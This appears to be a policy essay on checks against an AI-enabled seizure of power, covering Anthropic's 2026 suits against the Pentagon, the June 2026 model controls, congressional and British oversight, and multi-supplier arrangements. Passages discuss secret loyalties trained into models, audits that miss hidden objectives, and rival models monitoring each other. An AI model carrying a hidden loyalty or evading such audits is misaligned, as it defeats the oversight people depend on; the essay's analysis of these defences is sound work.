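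However, the Senate would probably not have approved the veto. Roosevelt could not have asked for a public vote on a secret weapon in 1943, and the senators' reaction in 1947 suggests that they would have rejected the veto in a later vote. Since 1958 the two countries have exchanged nuclear materials, technology and information under a published agreement, which Congress changed the law to permit, but the agreement gives Britain no veto over American weapons. A president could likewise grant an allied veto over AI quickly, but a successor could drop it. The Senate could make it more durable if two thirds of its members were willing to accept a foreign veto.

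### How far the precedent applies to AI

Britain and the United States were fighting the same enemy, and both leaders wanted to use the bomb, so we cannot learn from this case what would have happened if Britain had refused. A foreign leader asked to approve an obvious step towards dictatorship in Washington would have much better reasons to refuse than Churchill had in 1945.

The Quebec Agreement required consent only for attacks on other countries, and nobody in Washington was then trying to seize power at home. An AI agreement with similar wording would not stop a president from using the technology against domestic opponents.

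An ally's consent would also be harder to time. Dropping an atomic bomb was a single act that took months to prepare, and Wilson could give London nine weeks' notice. AI systems working throughout a government would make thousands of decisions a day, too many for an ally to approve one by one. The ally would have to consent beforehand, as with the votes on the model spec and deployment in MacAskill's proposal.

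The senators and officials who removed Britain's veto thought they were defending American independence. They were not plotting against anyone, and Britain signed the document that ended its own rights. A president who did plan to seize power might not need to remove an allied veto over AI, because ordinary politics could have done so years before.

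## Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon and the courts as a check

A federal judge can give orders to officials in Washington, whereas a British prime minister could only refuse an American president's request. In 2026 two American courts reviewed the government's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. One court ruled for Anthropic and the other for the government.

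Anthropic's two cases show how quickly judges act, who can ask them to, and how far they trust the executive when it invokes national security in a dispute about AI. But they are weak evidence about how courts would handle a coup, because they arose from a procurement dispute in which nobody was trying to seize power, the government defended its actions in court, and Anthropic could pay for lawyers. Courts would probably do worse in a real seizure of power.

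### How a contract dispute became a government-wide ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets by itself. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

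That autumn the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He added that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

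Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off Claude within hours. The formal determination followed on 3 March. The only analysis supporting it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic.

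Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers sensitive national security systems, and Anthropic could challenge its use in an ordinary federal court. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers information technology more widely, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it. Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
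|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Emergency relief | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the government |
| Appeals | Government appealed the March order; both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

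### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The department had given the company a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply chain concern until the press reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth then announced the ban in posts that also attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin rejected that argument.

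She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a danger. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, to say they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

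The designation also failed to meet the requirements of section 3252. Congress defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to forbid military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

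Anthropic lost one argument about presidential power. Lin held that it had not shown that Trump lacked the authority to order all agencies to drop a supplier. Her order protects Anthropic from retaliation, but it leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and buy from someone else. The order therefore does not prevent the government from using another company's AI for the surveillance or weapons that Anthropic objected to.

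### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The three-judge panel that issued this order included Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented.

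Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the main opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and does not mention an adversary. Katsas read "manipulate" neutrally, to mean skilful control, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. The company admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas noted that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. He also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad.

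Lin had examined what appear to be the same incidents and found little of substance in them. The Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. In the military incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

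Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion. Her main objection was that, under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The quotation appears in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Henderson did not rule on free speech because she had already decided that the statute did not authorise the designation.

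The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the split between the courts, but not their disagreement about retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's reasoning about retaliation. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and officials kept negotiating. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk only when the talks failed, so Katsas concluded that they did it because Anthropic refused to agree, not because of its speech.

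Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term. But a failed negotiation over military uses does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. Lin was reviewing those broader bans and Katsas was not, and each judge is most convincing about the actions in their own case.

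Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### The government's best argument

An army needs to know that its equipment will work, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Amodei, unlike the president, is not elected, so a supplier that can decide which lawful operations go ahead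 has taken over a public decision.

The possibility of a company-led seizure strengthens the argument. The government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and political judgments into a future model, which is close to a secret loyalty. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Her answer was reasonable on the evidence she had, but a company with much better AI than its auditors might be able to hide a loyalty from them. A government facing that danger would need to remove a supplier quickly, perhaps before it had proof.

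The same authority could help a president seize power. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, but its own lawyers would normally be the first to decide what is lawful. Suppose a company trained its military models to refuse orders to arrest members of Congress, and a president called the arrests lawful. On the majority's reading of section 4713, the secretary could argue that the refusal made the company a supply chain risk. The president could then replace the company's models with a more obedient supplier's while the company went to court.

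### Speed, standing and deference

Anthropic obtained its first relief on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order and 17 days after it sued. That is quick by human standards, but an AI system that did 30 days of human thinking per day would do 810 days' worth in those 27 days. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse emergency relief and ruled 200 days after the case was filed.

The bans harmed Anthropic while the lawsuits were pending. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about its status, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction stopped most of the damage but did not cover the section 4713 designation, which has stayed in force. That designation prevents contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The Pentagon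 originally gave its offices 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline would have passed on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was legal.

Anthropic had standing, the right to bring a case, because the government had named it and cost it business. Under section 4713, only a party that has received notice of the action can petition the court, and it has 60 days to do so. Americans whom the military might have watched could not have brought either case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former military leaders and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but a brief cannot start a case. People who suspect secret surveillance have struggled to sue before. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and others lacked standing because they could not show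 that the government was about to intercept their own communications.

The two courts also differed in how much they trusted the executive. Lin accepted that she owed it deference on national security, but she compared its stated fears with its conduct. Katsas wrote that the executive's national security assessments called for more deference than usual. At the hearing in May, he and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If opacity and distrust are enough, the government could exclude any AI company it stopped trusting.

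### What courts could do during a seizure

Courts could check a seizure of power only if someone brought a case. In an executive-led seizure, dismissed officials could sue over their jobs, and a company that refused to cooperate could sue as Anthropic did. In a joint seizure, the company would be helping the president and so would have no reason to sue, and people outside the project might not know there was anything to challenge. A company-led seizure is the easiest for courts to deal with because the government itself, if it notices in time, can ask for a search warrant or an injunction and send police to enforce it.

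The evidence would also be harder to get. Trump and Hegseth had published their reasons on social media, and the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. A careful plotter would classify the decision and give a dull technical reason for it. Judges can read classified documents in private, but they have to know which ones to ask for, and a judge inclined to defer would probably accept a plausible explanation.

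A successful lawsuit might protect few people besides the plaintiff. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. An injunction may now go only as far as needed to give each plaintiff complete relief. This limit did not hurt Anthropic, which needed protection only for itself, but it would matter if a president used AI to detain thousands of opponents, since one prisoner's injunction would not free the others. The ruling left class actions available and did not decide whether courts can still cancel an agency's rule for everyone, but both routes take time to litigate.

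Courts also depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders. Judges have few staff of their own, and the marshals who enforce their orders belong to the Justice Department. A judge can fine or jail an official for contempt, but the president can pardon criminal contempt. In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan deportees to El Salvador. He ruled on the same day that their lawyers sued, but the planes did not turn back. The government argued that it had broken no binding order, partly because the planes had already left American airspace.

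Counts of alleged noncompliance with court orders since 2025 are troubling but hard to interpret. The Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration by mid-July 2025. In 57 of them, about a third, officials faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court. These accusations do not prove defiance, and some disputes concerned delay or missing information. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders in 74 cases that he said the immigration agency had violated that month. Those cases came during a rush of arrests, so some violations may have resulted more from disorganisation than from defiance. Neither count measures the share of all orders that the government disobeys.

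The government has also obeyed rulings that were major defeats for it. In 1952 President Truman returned the steel mills he had seized as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him. In December 2025 the Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while the case continued, and about a week later he announced that the troops would leave. When the Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026, the government stopped collecting them, though Trump imposed new ones under another law. In Anthropic's case the government appealed Lin's March injunction but never sought an emergency stay, and she found in August that the injunction had restored the earlier situation.

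These presidents stayed in office after losing a policy. A leader in the middle of a coup would face prison for giving up, so the presidents' obedience is weak evidence of what that leader would do. A court could still help by telling soldiers and officials that an order is illegal, which would give those who are hesitating a reason to refuse together. Lin similarly directed her relief at the agencies that would have carried out Trump's order, not at Trump, who was not a party to the case.

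That route depends on people in the agencies. If AI systems had replaced them, a court order would stop the seizure only if the systems had been built to obey judges over the president and nobody had since changed them. A court could order officials to keep the systems that way, but it would need independent experts with access to the models to check whether the officials had complied.

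## What Congress and allied governments could do about the model controls of June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration began deciding who could use the most capable American AI models, which gave Congress and allied governments reason to object. Unlike a court, neither has to wait for someone to sue. Congress can open an inquiry whenever it chooses, and an allied government can call the White House right away.

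By mid-October the administration had still not published its rules. Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered, who had access to them, or whether the rules stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Congress could hardly oversee a policy whose text was secret, and Britain could not tell whether its safety testers would get access to the next model.

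Nobody has shown that these controls were a step towards seizing power, and the new models' hacking ability was a real danger. But a plotter would want exclusive access to the best AI, and the controls gave the president a large say in who gets it.

### How a voluntary scheme came to work like a licence

The process began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps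 to choose. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order describes the scheme as voluntary and says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a company that felt coerced could not sue on the basis of the licensing clause. The order does not require reports to Congress or mention allied governments.

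On 8 June Just Security, a law and policy website, published a prediction that courts would immediately frustrate any compulsory scheme that lacked a plausible statutory basis. Four days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a power Congress had already granted, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a more limited version that the company had released widely that week. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut both models down for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

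Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the security concern. In AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a fair and transparent process. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic, saying it had handled Fable's vulnerabilities recklessly and damaged the government's trust. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

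The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic had waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, so a court might not have ruled on a lawsuit over Fable until the controls were nearly over. The lawsuit would also have been harder to win than the Pentagon case, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agencies.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. Later that month a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access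 to frontier AI models* (2026), said that the White House was taking over from companies the decision about who gets the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion. Both are correct about the effect, since any company that receives a White House request now knows what happened to Anthropic.

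Conner accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, but he is more worried about the secrecy. Under rules that outsiders cannot read, the government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

### What Congress asked for

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about it. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release any information about the framework.

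Conner wanted Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law letting a president restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose the decision and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could not override a restriction by its own vote alone, because the president must have the chance to veto the override. The law could avoid this problem by making every restriction lapse after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A stalemate would then end the restriction.

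The administration has preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes how Trump presided in September over the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to regulate themselves. The commitment is only "morally binding", so Congress could not enforce it in court. It would be least useful if a company and the president broke it together.

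### Congress's powers and the people who carry them out

A congressional committee can subpoena testimony and documents, and the full House or Senate can hold anyone who refuses in contempt. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to charge officials who withhold information on the president's instructions.

Congress can sue instead, which is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. Each chamber may also order its own officers to arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

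The AI companies would be easier for Congress to question than officials. The companies have their own records of what the government asked them to do, and executive privilege belongs to the president, not to them. A company might welcome a subpoena, since it could then tell Congress what had happened without seeming to volunteer it.

Congress can withhold money simply by not voting for it, and this control over spending is often called its strongest power. It would have done little in June, because sending a directive to Anthropic cost almost nothing. Robot soldiers or a government-wide AI system would cost far more, but the president might still have other money to draw on. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion that remains available until September 2029. During the government shutdown that autumn, the administration paid the troops with about $8 billion of unspent research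 money. An official who spends money without an appropriation can go to prison, but again only if the Justice Department prosecutes.

Congress could rewrite the export control law, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Congress has overridden fewer than one veto in twenty. In Trump's first term it did so once, for the annual defence bill, which is probably the best place to put limits on a president's control of AI.

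Congress can impeach and remove a president without his signature. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to convict and remove him. In January 2021 the House impeached Trump one week after the attack on the Capitol. The Senate voted a month later, after his term had ended, and fell ten votes short of convicting him. A president keeps every power of the office during the trial, including command of the armed forces.

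All these powers work better if Congress knows what is happening inside the agencies, and inspectors general are partly responsible for telling it. They have their own investigators and security clearances, and they report to both Congress and the head of their agency. One could examine how the National Security Agency decides which models to cover. But the secretary of defense can block some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told.

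The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The requirement therefore gives Congress at most 30 days' warning of a dismissal.

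The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, is harder to disable because a president cannot dismiss its head unilaterally. Congress could pass a law giving the agency's staff the same early access to frontier models that the executive branch now has. A president would be unlikely to sign it, but a veto would at least be public.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will chair the committees and decide when to issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas. The new Senate majority can also hold up the president's nominees until it receives documents.

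Enforcement will stay with the Justice Department and the courts. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Removing him from office would still take Republican votes.

The larger change may be in Congress's willingness to use its powers, because the Republican majorities of June 2026 could have issued the same subpoenas. A president's own party is often reluctant to investigate the president. This check therefore depends partly on when the last election was held, which is a serious weakness if the plotter can choose when to act.

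### Rozenshtein's argument that AI removes the human limits

Congress also relies on people inside the executive branch who leak, delay or refuse. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI will remove this limit on presidents. His title refers to the unitary executive theory, under which the president must control everything the executive branch does. The Supreme Court has moved towards this theory, but no president has been able to put it fully into practice, because one person cannot follow what nearly 3 million employees are doing, and those employees can misread an order or gradually stray from it.

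Rozenshtein expects AI to increase presidential power in several ways. AI-enabled attacks could keep the country in a permanent state of emergency. The government could use automated surveillance to enforce every law against everyone, and it could flood the public with personalised messages. Military AI would be opaque, secret and too fast for Congress to follow.

In his account, the most important change is in control of the bureaucracy. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo. This would in effect give the president a position on matters he had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic food labels. Rozenshtein says this requires nothing close to AGI. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was already using a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering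 deferred resignation.

He suggests that Congress require its own approval before the executive branch deploys very capable AI, let emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days, and create an inspector general for AI. He acknowledges obstacles, including vetoes, classification and both parties' fondness for presidential power when they hold it.

The best published reply is *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), by Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer. He agrees that AI could concentrate power, but thinks the greater change will come from information flowing up to a single model that advises the president. Few laws would restrain such a model, because most rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. But Congress could make the model's funding conditional on a record of every prompt and answer. Those records would be valuable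 evidence of a plot if someone outside the White House could read them in time.

DiNapoli's reply changes where Congress should look but doesn't make the danger much smaller. It is more reassuring that federal AI is still scattered. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, and about half were deployed or in pilot. Turning systems like these into a single system that carries out the president's will would take contracts, money and time, and Congress might notice. The scattering would be less reassuring if agencies replaced their staff with perfectly obedient AI agents, a possibility that LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* raises.

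The June controls did not require any of this technology. A slow and divided bureaucracy may frustrate a president who wants to change wetland policy nationwide, but only a few companies build frontier models, and one directive made Anthropic withdraw two of them.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. The directive of 12 June covered every foreign national, so as written it included the institute's British staff. By 15 June Downing Street was lobbying for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Anthropic restored the models two weeks later, after Commerce lifted the controls.

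The institute lost access again in September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for British testing, which had never happened before. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior official explaining that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

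The White House had a plausible security reason. It wanted to make sure American computer systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Press accounts disagree about how firm the instruction was. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes a request, while Butcher describes an order and says it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. After what had happened in June, the companies may not have seen much difference between a request and an order.

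On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI.

Britain had no right to this access. No British law lets the institute demand access to a model, and the memorandum on joint testing that the two governments signed in 2024 is not a treaty. The companies take part voluntarily, and their goodwill was not enough once the White House objected. A vote in an allied project like MacAskill's would have given Britain formal grounds for complaint.

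Even so, Britain did better than the senators, regaining its access within weeks while they were still waiting for information in November. Britain was probably asking for less, since American companies and agencies benefit when British testers find a flaw, whereas publishing the framework would expose the administration to criticism. A president hiding a plot would have much more reason to keep the testers out.

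Congress had legal powers that Britain lacked, but its majority did not use them to force disclosure of the framework.

The institute could still provide a warning. Its testers might miss a secret loyalty in a model, but they would notice if new models stopped arriving. That would be weak evidence of a plot, because the September request had an ordinary explanation. Even so, a British minister could tell members of Congress, who could ask the companies to explain under oath why the models had stopped.

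### What the Manchester Compact would bind

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

G20 declarations are not legally binding, and they require consensus, so the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia would all have to agree to the text. Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves, so any text he would sign is likely to be general. It might still give Britain a public promise to cite the next time the White House cuts off British testers.

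The compact's main principle, that AI should stay under human control, would not stop an AI-enabled coup, because a president whose robot soldiers obey every order would be complying with it. Independent checks would be more useful, but only if they covered models that governments use in secret and if the inspectors answered to someone other than the government they were inspecting.

A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market and fine companies that refuse. A similar British law would not depend on Washington's goodwill, but it would cover only models offered in Britain, and in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from every market within hours.

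## Several AI suppliers for the US military instead of one

Congress and Britain were both trying to influence a White House that could pressure each AI company separately. Another proposed safeguard is for the armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single company can subvert all of it. This is a fairly good defence against the head of a company, but it can backfire against a president, who can turn to another supplier if one refuses, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

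### How rival companies could check one another

A company that builds frontier models has the expertise to find faults in a rival's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. Davidson and colleagues think this matters most for finding secret loyalties. If one project were far ahead of its rivals, only its own staff could properly audit it, and the AI systems they used for the audit might have the same secret loyalty.

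Auditors need more than the ability to use a rival's product. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams that could see the training data found it. Companies don't want competitors to see that data, so auditors could instead question an AI system that has read the confidential material but cannot repeat it, though they would then have to trust that system too.

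Rival suppliers could also monitor each other's deployed models. For example, one company's model could review the orders that another company's model gives to a group of drones, and alert human officers if any looked wrong. Competition makes exclusive access to the best models harder to keep. A company with close rivals has to sell its best models or lose customers, so members of Congress and opposition parties can buy roughly the same strategic advice as the president.

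Davidson and colleagues propose a "balance of production", in which no provider supplies so many autonomous weapons that subverting them would be enough for a coup. The AI that designs and pilots the weapons must also come from several developers, because having several manufacturers is not enough if they all install the same developer's model. If three developers each supplied a third of a robot army and one third had a secret loyalty, the other two thirds could still resist. But all three parts of the army would take orders from the president, so the proposal does little about an illegal presidential order unless the developers have trained their models to refuse it.

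### One Western project or several

Governments could instead merge all Western AGI development into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in a Forethought study that this would concentrate power. The merger would remove the competitors best able to expose abuse, and the project would no longer need to sell its best models to keep customers. It would also bring AI development closer to the White House, since a president can follow one project more closely than five.

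Rules could counteract some of this by requiring the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, admit outside auditors, and refrain from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson object that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to drop. A monopoly could stop selling good models without losing business to rivals, as a competing company would. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen any plan that would reliably prevent a centralised project from ignoring its own rules once it had enormous power.

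The main argument for a single project is that companies competing with each other may cut short their safety tests for fear of being overtaken. Each additional project is also another chance for someone to build AI that escapes human control. Hadshar and Davidson reply that governments could regulate the race, and that competition also encourages companies to publish safety research and scrutinise one another. Merging the companies might also prompt China to speed up. Their point about regulation looks weaker after 2026, when the White House mostly left the companies to regulate themselves.

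Security is the other argument for merging. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, whereas a thief could target whichever of several companies had the weakest security. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could require strong security from every company. They also expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks.

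Much of this disagreement depends on which danger is greater. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and acknowledge that they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably prefer a single project that is free to pause, even if that made a coup more likely.

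### Shares for foreigners instead of votes for governments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a way to give foreigners a stake in American AI without a joint project between governments in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more ordinary corporations would develop AGI and sell shares around the world. Foreign governments, pension funds and individuals could buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The United States would continue to regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. The companies would also keep some data centres abroad, so that Washington could not easily seize everything.

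Bostrom argues that property law is well established, may be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI, and would be quicker to use. He expects the model to make extreme concentrations of power less likely, partly because the company and the government would each have a kind of veto over the other. Wealthy, politically connected investors would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover of the company.

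The two vetoes offer no protection in a joint seizure. Foreign shareholders might not be able to restrain the company's head either. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. A founder who held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, would control 91% of the votes if every other share carried one vote. Bostrom's numbers are only an illustration, and he says voting rights should ideally be spread widely. But he notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, although anyone can buy shares in them.

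He takes no position on whether one company or several should develop AGI, but he points out that a drawback of having several is that if one refuses to build a product because it would harm society, another may build it.

### Which suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms

When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems. The refusal had less force than a sole supplier's normally would, because the Pentagon had already found a second supplier, Elon Musk's company xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the deal on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

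OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Google signed on 27 April, according to the date in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

| Company | Agreed | Permitted use | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February | All lawful use | None reported |
| OpenAI | 27 February | All lawful purposes | No mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions; OpenAI runs its own safeguards |
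| Google | 27 April | Any lawful government purpose | No domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; Google has no veto |

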